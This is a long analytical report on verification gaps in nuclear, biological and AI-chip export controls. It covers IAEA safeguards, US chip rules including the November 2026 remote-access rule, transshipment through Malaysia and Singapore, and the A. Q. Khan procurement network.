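# Verification gaps in nuclear, biological and semiconductor controls

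## How controls on dangerous technology work and where they leak

Controls on dangerous technology are the treaties, licensing laws and inspections through which states try to keep certain materials, equipment and computer chips away from certain users. Nuclear controls developed from the 1950s onward, an international ban on biological weapons took effect in 1975, and in October 2022 the United States began to restrict the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. None of these controls prevents all diversion, which is the movement of a controlled item to an unauthorised user or use. A verification gap is a point where diversion can happen without the responsible state or agency finding out.

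### Promising, denying and checking

States try to limit weapons they fear through promises, export controls and verification. They promise not to build the weapon themselves. To deny others the means to build it, they require a government licence to sell listed goods abroad. Verification is the use of inspection or measurement to test whether the promise and the licence conditions are being kept.

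The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, online text), the main nuclear treaty, combines a promise, a verification system and an export control. In Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Article III.1 requires these states to accept safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs, on all their peaceful nuclear material. Article III.2 bars every party from supplying these states with nuclear material, or equipment especially designed to process or produce it, unless the material is under safeguards. Article X lets a party leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

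These instruments have different limits. A country that has not joined the treaty does not violate it by building a bomb. A firm may break no export law if it sells a machine that is not on any control list and does not know the machine will end up in a weapons plant. A clean inspection report on a declared plant is poor evidence about an undeclared one. Calling a regime a failure therefore requires knowing which instrument failed or was missing.

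### The institutions

The IAEA, an autonomous organisation within the UN system, was founded in 1957. Its main tool is the comprehensive safeguards agreement, a treaty under which a state declares all its nuclear material and the IAEA verifies it. Many states also have an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and access to look for undeclared nuclear activity. The IAEA counted 144 of these protocols at the end of June 2025. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency in 2025 carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

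The IAEA cannot punish violations itself. Its 35-country board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, which decides whether to impose sanctions (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*, a comparison of five security agreements). Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also review the treaty at periodic conferences, with little recent success. The May 2026 conference ended deadlocked over Iran (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*), and the 2015 and 2022 conferences had also each stalled over a single regional issue.

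Article III.2 does not list the equipment it covers, so suppliers decided that among themselves. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began meeting in 1975, a year after India exploded a nuclear device and showed that countries could misuse technology they had received for peaceful purposes. The Group has 48 participating governments and two control lists, according to its description of itself in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The Trigger List covers goods especially designed for nuclear use, and exporting them triggers a demand for safeguards in the receiving country. The Dual-Use List covers goods that also have ordinary industrial uses. The Group's guidelines are not legally binding. Each government issues licences under its own law, and the Group has no formal secretariat and does not decide on applications collectively.

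The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits the development, production, acquisition, transfer, stockpiling and use of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. It operates mainly through conferences, annual meetings of the parties and an Implementation Support Unit, whose report the meetings consider, according to a UNODA document. In December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a working group on strengthening the convention that the treaty provides no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) records that the working group's session a year earlier had closed without a final report.

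Biological export controls come chiefly from the Australia Group, an informal body of governments that keeps common lists of pathogens, toxins, chemicals and the equipment for making them. The Wassenaar Arrangement does similar work for conventional arms and dual-use technology such as electronics. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, an early 2025 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that adding an item to the Wassenaar lists requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years, and that the founding document rules out controls directed at any particular state.

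Membership of these groups is voluntary, but UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to establish and enforce domestic controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including controls on end users. A committee of the Council tracks how states carry this out, but it has no inspectors of its own.

The United States imposed its chip controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, partly because the arrangement could not be used for a measure aimed at China. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, restricted the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. American designers then sold China slightly slower chips that BIS judged nearly comparable for training AI models, so it widened the rules in October 2023. It widened them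 again in December 2024 and January 2025. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to foreign-made goods produced with US technology. One version, from December 2024, covers foreign chip-making equipment that contains any US-origin chip. Because chips made on American machines count as US-origin, CSIS concludes that the term covers effectively every chip in the world.

US policy on chip controls has since changed direction. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, BIS issued a worldwide licensing framework for AI chips in January 2025 and announced that May that it would not enforce it. BIS formally rescinded most of the framework in November 2026, in the same rule that introduced new controls.

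### From the factory to the user

When a data centre in Southeast Asia buys an AI chip that an American company designed and a factory in Taiwan made, the exporter must first classify the chip against a control list. On the US list, advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090.

CSIS cites an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the product reaches its customer. Few firms along the way see much beyond their own suppliers and buyers, so controls leak because each sale looks harmless to the seller. A chip factory may have the full design but know very little about who will end up with the product. BIS has responded by requiring factories and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip, and in November 2026 it narrowed the ways of rebutting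 that presumption.

Nuclear suppliers met the same problem in the early 1990s, when evidence emerged that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had used dual-use items outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines to build items on the Trigger List (the Group's history does not name the country). The Group responded by creating the Dual-Use List, but the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's procurement network later showed how much a buyer could still assemble from scattered suppliers.

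The exporter then applies for a licence, stating the buyer, the destination and the use, and BIS weighs these along with the item itself. Nuclear suppliers also ask for formal assurances from the receiving government. Many systems have a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects a prohibited end use. The Suppliers Group's version dates from 2004, according to the IAEA circular. These checks still depend heavily on what the buyer declares, and a front company will make false declarations to get approval.

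Controlled goods often travel by indirect routes. Transshipment means sending goods through an intermediate country on the way to their final destination, and re-export means shipping an imported controlled item onward to another country. Most of this is ordinary trade, but controls can fail when goods pass through a permissive jurisdiction, a country whose law, enforcement or politics does not stop them. Such a country is not necessarily acting in bad faith. When CSIS surveyed America's allies, it found that none had a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule and that the European Union had no end-user restrictions short of sanctions. A resale that US law forbids may therefore be legal where it happens.

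A government that imports the most sensitive nuclear goods, such as weapons-usable material and enrichment technology, promises not to pass them to a third government without the exporter's consent. The United States instead controls the resale of chips by requiring a licence for re-export, and in some cases for transfer within a country. In November 2026, citing diversion risks, it extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excluded qualifying buyers with American headquarters. The nuclear arrangement has the advantage that the importing state has made a commitment, whereas the state where a chip is resold may not have agreed to anything.

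Controls depend heavily on whether anyone checks what the final user does with the goods. For most dual-use goods, the exporting state does this through end-use checks, which are visits by its officials or others acting for it to confirm that an item is where the buyer declared and is being used as declared. These visits cover only a fraction of shipments and normally need the host country's cooperation, and a user who has notice of one can prepare for it. Inspectors monitor nuclear material far more closely, but a government can refuse them access too.

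Iran is the current case. The IAEA (2026) reported to its board that it had warned Iran in January 2026 that without declarations and access it could not rule out the diversion of declared material. Iran replied that acts of aggression and continuing threats had made it legally untenable to implement safeguards normally. An Associated Press story in the Daily Herald reported that inspectors still could not visit the sites affected by the June 2025 war, and that the agency could give no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium.

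Chips are harder to control than uranium in one respect, because people can use them without taking delivery. A company in Shanghai can rent computing time on chips that never leave Malaysia. BIS (2026) described its November rule as aligning the controls on remote access with those on physical shipment. The rule requires a licence when an exporter knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster notes that the control also applies when a data centre changes from a permitted use to a prohibited one after the original export. Customs officers cannot detect such a change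 from shipping documents, so someone would have to examine the data centre's customers or workloads.

### How the three regimes compare

| Regime | What it controls | How easily someone can hide or copy it | Who may inspect | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Uranium, plutonium, and the plants and machines that process them | Nobody can copy the material, and inspectors can measure it; parts for the plants can pass as ordinary industrial goods | IAEA inspectors, under an agreement with each state | The UN Security Council, after a report from the IAEA's board; national courts, for exporters |
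| Biological | Pathogens, toxins and the equipment that grows or processes them | Very easily: organisms multiply, and a vaccine laboratory uses much of the same equipment | No international inspectorate; national authorities at home | States consult one another or turn to the Security Council; national courts, for individuals and firms |
| Advanced chips | Chips, the machines that make them, related software and, since November 2026, large-scale remote use | Few factories can copy them; traders can easily carry, resell or rent them out | US officials, where the host country cooperates | The US Commerce Department and US courts; allied governments under their own laws |

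The nuclear regime has a standing inspectorate partly because plutonium does not reproduce. Once an inspector has counted it and sealed the container, the count stays accurate. A count of vials in a freezer can quickly become outdated, since a laboratory can grow a new stock from a trace of the old one. This suggests that the lack of a biological inspectorate is only partly a failure of political will. Political will has still mattered, though. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected one proposed verification method out of concern for proprietary information.

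Chip controls are largely US law applied abroad, which has the advantage that BIS can change its rules without Russia's agreement. The industry also has chokepoints, the best known being the Dutch company ASML, the sole supplier of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. But the United States needs other governments to deny exports of what it does not make itself, such as ASML's machines, and to police what has already left its territory, and no treaty obliges them to do either. After October 2022, an American official acknowledged to Reuters that unilateral controls would lose effectiveness over time unless other countries joined.

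### Why seizures do not measure the leak

The most readily available figures, which count seizures, fines and prosecutions, are a poor guide to how much gets through. If D diversions take place in a year and each has a probability p of being discovered, about p × D cases will be on record. We would expect ten cases from 20 diversions if half are discovered, or from 500 if one in fifty is, and the record alone is not enough to distinguish the two. The trend is not much more reliable, because a doubling of cases may reflect more smuggling or simply more investigators.

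The recorded cases are also unlikely to be typical. Careless sellers get caught more often than state procurement services do, so the record probably understates the competent part of the trade, which matters most.

Statisticians can estimate the size of a hidden population from the overlap between two independent lists, a method ecologists use to count fish. If customs officers find 40 smuggling cases, an intelligence service independently finds 30, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 6, or 200. The method fails when the lists depend on each other, as they usually would here, because customs officers often open a crate after a tip from intelligence. Such tips increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

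Diversion is also hard to count because a restricted user may have obtained controlled goods legally. According to CSIS, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained a 2024 model on Nvidia A100 chips stockpiled before the October 2022 controls, and its R1 model on H800 chips, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023. Neither purchase would count as smuggling, though both weakened the policy. Remote access is even harder to classify. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements contestable, so two analysts could reasonably count the same data centre differently.

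Two cases described by Wasil and colleagues give some idea of how much can go undetected. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, and defectors exposed it. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspections found violations afterwards. Anyone who had judged either country by its detected violations shortly before the disclosure would have been badly wrong.

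The IAEA cannot measure hidden diversion of nuclear material, but it does report how much it can conclude about each country. For 2024 it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. For another 61 states with an Additional Protocol in force, it could draw that conclusion only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared activities. Its conclusion was also limited to declared material for 31 states without a protocol. It drew no conclusion for 15 states whose agreements contained an outdated exemption for small quantities. No agency publishes comparable country-by-country conclusions for pathogens or chips.

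## Checking buyers and transit countries

No agency certifies that a country's imported chips have stayed where they were sent, so a licensing officer has to judge each sale largely from documents. The officer assesses both the buyer and the receiving country, because a weakness in either can allow diversion. Suppose a company in Johor, the centre of Malaysia's data-centre boom, wants to buy 10,000 advanced AI chips.

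### Judging the buyer

The officer would start with ownership. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that advanced chips need a licence wherever they go if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Shanghai company therefore counts as a Chinese buyer. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), a briefing for exporters, tells sellers to analyse "ultimate beneficial ownership", which means tracing each layer of ownership back to individual people. This is slow where company registers show only the immediate shareholders.

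The officer also needs to know whether a blacklisted firm controls the buyer. The Entity List names foreign parties that need a licence to receive US goods, which BIS often refuses. The Affiliates Rule extended these restrictions to foreign companies owned 50 percent or more by listed parties. BIS suspended that rule for a year from November 2025, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, and returned to restricting, in general, only the companies on the list. A fixed percentage is easy to apply but a rough measure of control. A company 49 percent owned by a listed firm would have fallen outside the Affiliates Rule even if no other shareholder held more than 5 percent.

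An officer would next check the buyer's business history, and would be wary of a company that registered last year, employs no engineers and wants to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on its first order. But a short history is weak evidence in this trade. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that data-centre investment in Malaysia rose from RM1.25 billion in 2021 to RM95.8 billion (about $23 billion) in the first half of 2026 alone, so many honest buyers must also be new.

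Physical capacity is harder to fake. A standard server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 10,000 chips would need roughly 12.5 megawatts before cooling. If the buyer's building has a 3-megawatt supply, most of the chips are probably meant for somewhere else. A large power contract is limited evidence of capacity, though. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project who said that operators may sign up for large amounts of electricity ahead of demand to lock in the price, even at the risk of a penalty for not using it. The officer would learn more by asking what transformers and cooling the buyer has already installed.

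Resale terms show whether the buyer means to keep the chips. A distributor has an ordinary commercial reason to sell them on, so the officer has to vet customers the distributor may not have found yet. A licence can forbid resale without permission or name the building where the chips must stay. The Bureau of Industry and Security has also begun to examine the buyer's own customers. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires applicants who want to sell certain chips to China or Macau to show how the purchaser screens customers, to list remote users and to have a third party test the goods.

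Sellers also do some vetting. Teoh reports that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to cap Chinese business at 49 percent of their services. This is better than nothing, but Nvidia has an interest in making the sale, and a percentage cap lets a partner's Chinese business grow as fast as the rest of its business.

A buyer can pass all these tests and still be a poor risk if the destination country does not control its exports. The officer would want to know whether the country licenses re-exports, whether its customs service records who imported what, and whether it admits American officials for end-use checks.

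### Why some countries let goods through

A country may let controlled goods through because it has no law against shipping them onward, because it has a law but cannot enforce it, because the trade is profitable, or because its government disagrees with the control. The remedy depends on the reason. Help with drafting legislation does little for a government that has the law but lacks inspectors, and training inspectors will not change the mind of a government that objects to the policy.

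Dubai is the best-known nuclear example. A. Q. Khan's network, which sold uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, ran much of its trade through companies there. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted a ship bound for Libya and found centrifuge parts that a Malaysian engineering firm had made and sent to Dubai. The firm said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysian police cleared it. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates had a comprehensive export control law at the time. The Emirates passed one in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010.

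The missing law was only part of the explanation. Dubai had grown rich on re-exports, and its free zones existed to move goods in and out with little formality, so it also had a commercial reason not to scrutinize shipments. In February 2007 BIS asked for comments on a new category of "destinations of diversion concern", which would have meant tighter licensing for whole countries. The Emirates passed their law that August, and BIS never created the category. The timing suggests that the prospect of losing easy access to American goods helped persuade the Emirates, though embarrassment over Khan's network was also pushing them to act.

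In Malaysia today all four reasons apply to some extent. The law still has a gap. Teoh notes that the country requires no licence to import AI chips and does not oblige data centres to say who their end users are. Capacity is also a problem. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the American rules without knowing who was importing the chips, and that he had asked Washington for a list. The list would let officials track shipments in a public registry, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The request is reasonable, but Malaysia lacks these records partly because it does not require an import licence. It could collect the names itself by making importers declare them.

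Malaysia has a large commercial interest in data centres. Mustaffa reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026, and people in the industry told Teoh that about half of its 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim also told parliament that Malaysia would not agree to any condition that stopped Chinese companies from investing in the country and making chips there for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

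With a list of importers, Malaysian officials would know where to look, but they would still have to be willing to act against companies that rent much of the industry's space.

### Malaysia's permits and the airport seizures

In July 2025, under American pressure, Malaysia began requiring a permit for high-performance AI chips of US origin leaving the country, including those only passing through. The requirement is based on the catch-all provision of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, under which the shipper must give the authorities 30 days' notice. This gave customs officers grounds under Malaysian law to stop a shipment that previously might have broken only American law.

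Officers have since used it at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. On 5 June 2026 they found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, worth RM52.9 million, in the airport's free trade zone, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). On 15 October they found another 30, worth about RM50 million ($12.2 million), in the same zone, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Customs said both shipments carried false declarations and were bound for another Asian destination. It believed a single syndicate was behind these and three other attempts.

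Officials withheld much of what an outsider would need to judge the cases. They would not say where the chips were going, so the public record does not establish that the destination was China. They also would not say where the chips came from, beyond "an Asian country" in October, or name the Malaysian companies that had handled the shipments. Neither report gives the model or number of chips. The June servers were worth about RM735,000 each and the October servers about RM1.67 million, which suggests that the October servers held newer chips or more of them. If every server held eight chips, a common arrangement, the two seizures together took 816 chips.

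The seizures are evidence that Malaysia enforces its permit rule at least some of the time. Like all seizure counts, they are little help in estimating how often smugglers succeed. Nobody has said whether the inspections were routine or followed a tip.

A permit requirement for chips leaving the country also has no effect on chips that stay. In 2025 Malaysia looked into reports that a Chinese company was developing AI there on servers with Nvidia chips, and found no evidence of illicit trade. That finding may well be correct, but it is not very reassuring, because a company that can use the chips in Malaysia doesn't need to trade or ship them.

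### What Singapore's figures prove

Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's global chip revenue, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there, according to 2025 statistics in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Critics of Singapore have often interpreted the difference as smuggling on an enormous scale.

Nearly all the Nvidia chips billed to Singapore are used in other countries, on either reading of the 1 percent figure. Invoices to Singapore make up $22 of every $100 in Nvidia's sales. If the 1 percent refers to all Nvidia's chips worldwide, and those chips cost about the average, then $1 worth stayed in Singapore and $21 worth, or 95 percent of the amount billed there, went elsewhere. If it refers only to the chips billed to Singapore, then 99 percent went elsewhere.

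Billing practice can explain why more chips are billed to Singapore than delivered there. Multinational companies often buy through a regional office in Singapore and have the supplier deliver to a data centre in another country. Nvidia gives this explanation in its financial filings, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the vast majority of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. An American cloud company could legally pay from Singapore for servers in Johor, which would add to the gap.

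The gap shows that an invoice address is a poor guide to where chips end up, but not that the chips went to authorised users. If buyers diverted one in a hundred of the chips that went elsewhere, those chips would account for 0.21 percent of Nvidia's revenue, or $210 million on sales of $100 billion. That is more than eight times the value of the two Malaysian seizures, yet it would not show up in the national figures. Detecting it would require delivery records for each buyer, followed by checks at the delivery address.

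The billing pattern also limits what Singapore can do, because its customs officers cannot inspect goods that never arrive there. The government says it does not enforce other countries' export controls. It can punish dishonesty under its own law, and prosecutors have charged executives with deceiving server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. But a fraud case requires a false statement to someone, so a resale that breaks only American law may not be an offence in Singapore.

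### Why rented computing escapes a control on location

A Shanghai company that rents chips in Johor, Malaysia, can send its training data and code there, pay for several weeks of computing, and download the finished AI model. An inspector who visited would still count the right number of servers, even though the company had obtained the model that the export control was supposed to deny it.

For years, American law permitted renting out exported chips through the cloud. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS said its export rules did not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. On this view, the chips were exported only once, to Malaysia, and renting them out was a service. The opinion probably did little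 harm when cloud customers mostly wanted storage and office software. Mustaffa notes that after the controls of October 2022, Chinese companies reportedly turned to Southeast Asia to lease the best chips.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS tried to close both routes with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers public comments. The rule came into force on 19 November 2026, and the comment period runs until 19 January 2027. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

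The licence requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The exception for American buyers also covers subsidiaries of American companies if the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian company there has to apply for one. This makes some sense because American courts and investigators can reach an American parent far more easily, but it also gives American companies an advantage over their local competitors.

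The other part is the control on remote use, which applies to data centres around the world and has a threshold of about 760 H100s' worth of processing performance. It depends on what the seller knows, but "knowledge" in American export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres networked to share work count together, which stops an operator from staying under the limit by spreading one customer's work across several buildings. The usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content does not apply.

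The threshold is low compared with the largest data centres, and the 760 chips would draw about one megawatt of Malaysia's 1,400. But a customer just below the threshold could still train a model that was impressive two years ago, though probably not one that is competitive now. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which score about the same as H100s on this measure. A cluster of 760 would supply that in about five months.

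BIS will decide applications for the data-centre licence case by case. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

This exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but it will be hard to police. The same chips can rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model overnight, and an inspector could not tell from the hardware which they were doing. The operator would have to know who owns its customers and what they run, in countries where the law may not require anyone to disclose either.

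### How the governments replied

The Southeast Asian governments mostly avoided confronting Washington. Wong offered to help with American checks on companies in Singapore, as his government had done in June 2025, and said the country could manage the effect on transshipment. Tham reports that Wong was more concerned about the chips that companies use within Singapore. Singaporean and American officials agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country did not want to be a transshipment hub and would examine data centres more closely, and that Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the likely effects.

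Malaysia's response was more mixed. It told data centres to comply (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026) and asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the treatment of services to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). On 1 December Anwar told parliament that Malaysia could accept a condition that chips American companies make in the country go only to the United States. The November rule instead concerns chips that sellers ship into Malaysia, so his answer left it unclear how far the government would help to enforce that rule. By 6 December he was calling the restrictions quite worrying but under control for now, and had asked two ministers to assess the impact (Malaysiakini, *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions*, 2026).

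Singapore and Malaysia also suggested that the United States had not told them enough. Singaporean authorities said the United States had given them limited information or assistance in their 2025 investigation of several companies. One was Megaspeed, a data-centre company that the United States suspects of diverting Nvidia chips. Johari said on 10 November that Malaysia was not investigating Megaspeed's local arm because it had no credible evidence or formal request from a foreign authority.

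After Washington blacklisted seven firms later that month, Malaysia quickly told the operators of its 117 data-centre projects not to host them or do business with them. That gives some support to Johari's claim that his officials lack information more than willingness. But dropping seven notorious companies was about the least Malaysia could do, and it shows little about how the government would treat a large, respectable Chinese tenant.

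### The case against licensing whole countries

Critics argue that a licence requirement for a whole country mostly burdens honest buyers. A simple calculation supports them if diversion is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applications come from buyers who intend to divert the chips. An officer who catches 80 percent of the dishonest buyers and wrongly refuses 5 percent of the honest ones will turn away 16 diverters and 49 legitimate companies. About three-quarters of the refusals are mistakes, four diverters still get chips, and all the honest applicants have had to wait.

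There are early signs of such costs. Bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects with many Chinese customers, or with no clear way to comply with the American rules, could struggle to find funding. A source in Shanghai thought that up to half of the capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never materialise. These estimates come from people with a stake in the matter, several of them anonymous, and the bankers spoke a few days before BIS announced the rule, when the Megaspeed scandal had already frightened lenders. Some of the lost business, such as any cancelled cluster for a restricted Chinese customer, is also what the rule was meant to stop rather than collateral damage.

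A stronger defence of country-wide licensing is that the alternatives come too late. A blacklist works only after investigators have identified a company. By then the chips may be gone, and a new company can take its place. A licence requirement lets BIS examine an unfamiliar buyer before the sale. The burden on honest buyers then depends on how quickly BIS can clear them, so Singapore's talks about trusted access matter. If known buyers can qualify once and then order freely, licensing officers have more time to check unfamiliar ones.

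Critics also say that the trade will move to the next hub. Khan's network did something similar when it turned to workshops in Malaysia and traders in Dubai, where nobody was enforcing the controls that European governments had tightened. It is too early to tell whether the chip trade will move, since the rule has been in force for only a few weeks. Smuggling routes outside the five countries may already exist. Taiwan reportedly suspects that smugglers have sent Nvidia chips to China through Japan, which is not on the list.

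Rerouting crates through a new country should be much easier than relocating a data centre. A smuggler can change airports within days and needs little more than a new company and a willing freight agent. An operator that rents computing to Chinese customers needs land, cooling and many megawatts of power, which take years to assemble, and the data-centre control would still apply in the new country. Traders are therefore most likely to evade the rule by avoiding the five listed countries, and BIS will probably have to keep adding to the list.

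## Tracing parts and designs through many suppliers

A licensing officer can vet a buyer only when someone applies for a licence, and most of the parts in a weapon do not require one. Control lists cover complete systems and the parts made specially for them. They include uranium enrichment plants and their most distinctive components, but such a plant also needs metal, pipes, motors and machine tools of the kinds that breweries and car factories buy. Governments could not list all of these without licensing a large share of the world's trade in machinery.

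A supplier can conclude little from one odd order. Suppose one in 10,000 customers for precision metal parts is buying for a secret weapons programme, and that a warning sign, such as unusual secrecy about drawings, appears with 80 percent of those customers and 5 percent of honest ones. When a supplier notices the sign, the chance that the customer is buying for a weapons programme is still only about 0.16 percent, so the supplier would usually be right to fill the order. If four suppliers each notice a different sign of similar strength, and someone learns that all four orders came from the same customer, the chance rises to about 87 percent. That figure is probably too high, because it assumes the signs are independent, and some honest customers are secretive with everybody. But the increase from combining signs explains why buyers for weapons programmes try so hard to keep their suppliers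 from sharing information.

### The Khan network

Khan learned about enrichment in the early 1970s while working in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco, and he took designs home to Pakistan. After India's nuclear test in 1974, he built a network of mostly European suppliers for Pakistan's own bomb programme. He later used some of the same people to sell to other countries.

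Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published one of the most detailed official accounts. It relies heavily on statements by B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who handled much of the network's trade, and in places it reads like a defence of Malaysia. But its dates and quantities come partly from factory records, so they deserve more trust than Tahir's statements about his associates.

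Tahir told the police that he began shipping for Khan in 1994 or 1995, when he sent two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran through Dubai. An Iranian paid about $3 million in cash for them. Libya approached Khan in 1997, and by Tahir's account it later received uranium and centrifuges by air from Pakistan. The network also set out to equip a workshop in Libya with machines from Spain and Italy, to make parts that the Libyans could not buy abroad. Tahir named middlemen from Germany, Switzerland, Turkey and Britain, some of whom had known Khan for decades. The police described a loose network in which some suppliers probably knew what they were helping to build and others did not.

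The Malaysian firm was Scomi Precision Engineering, known as SCOPE, which had about 30 permanent staff at a factory in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. In 2001 Tahir offered it what he said was oil and gas work, and the next year he placed a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, there as a consultant. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium, which the police said was not a controlled item, from the Singapore subsidiary of a German metals company. It made 14 types of part and sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The order was worth RM13 million, or about $3.4 million. The police found no document showing that SCOPE had sent anything to Libya.

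Tinner's secrecy was a sign that something was wrong. He took back the drawings whenever the factory finished a part and erased drawings from its computers. When he left in October 2003, he took a hard disk and his own personnel file. The staff believed he was protecting trade secrets, which was reasonable because the workshop machined parts to other people's designs. Inspecting the parts more closely would not have helped them much. Experts at Malaysia's nuclear regulator, who knew about the seizure when they examined photographs of the parts, wrote that these "could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components".

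The police may well have been right to clear SCOPE, but they were not in a good position to judge the company impartially. CBS News reported at the time that the prime minister's son controlled SCOPE and had been a business associate of Tahir's.

On 4 October 2003 officials searched a German-owned ship, the BBC China, at the Italian port of Taranto and removed five containers bound for Libya. The boxes in them carried SCOPE's logo. Tahir claimed that the same ship also carried a Turkish supplier's goods for the Libyan workshop, which went through untouched, and that another load of electrical equipment reached Libya through Dubai two weeks later. If he was right, officials missed part of the Libyan cargo even though they had been told which ship to search.

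Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear programme. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* describes the documents Libya then handed over as a "mother lode" for investigators, because they included designs and identified SCOPE as a source of parts. Much of what is now known about the network therefore came from a customer that decided to cooperate. Without the documents, investigators would have had to trace the network from its shipments.

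### What governments knew, and whom they punished

A small factory in Malaysia made parts that Malaysian law did not cover, uncontrolled metal was sold in Singapore, and crates of machine parts passed through Dubai. It is hard to blame any of the three for failing to infer a centrifuge plant from what it could see. Germany and Switzerland had a better chance, since some of the middlemen had dealt with Khan since the 1980s and both countries belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Malaysian police made this point somewhat angrily. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) adds that the network also bought aluminium for making parts in Switzerland, which suggests that the gap in Malaysian law was not the only problem.

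Pakistan's government maintained that Khan had acted alone. But centrifuges and uranium left the country by air, so it is hard to believe that no official noticed.

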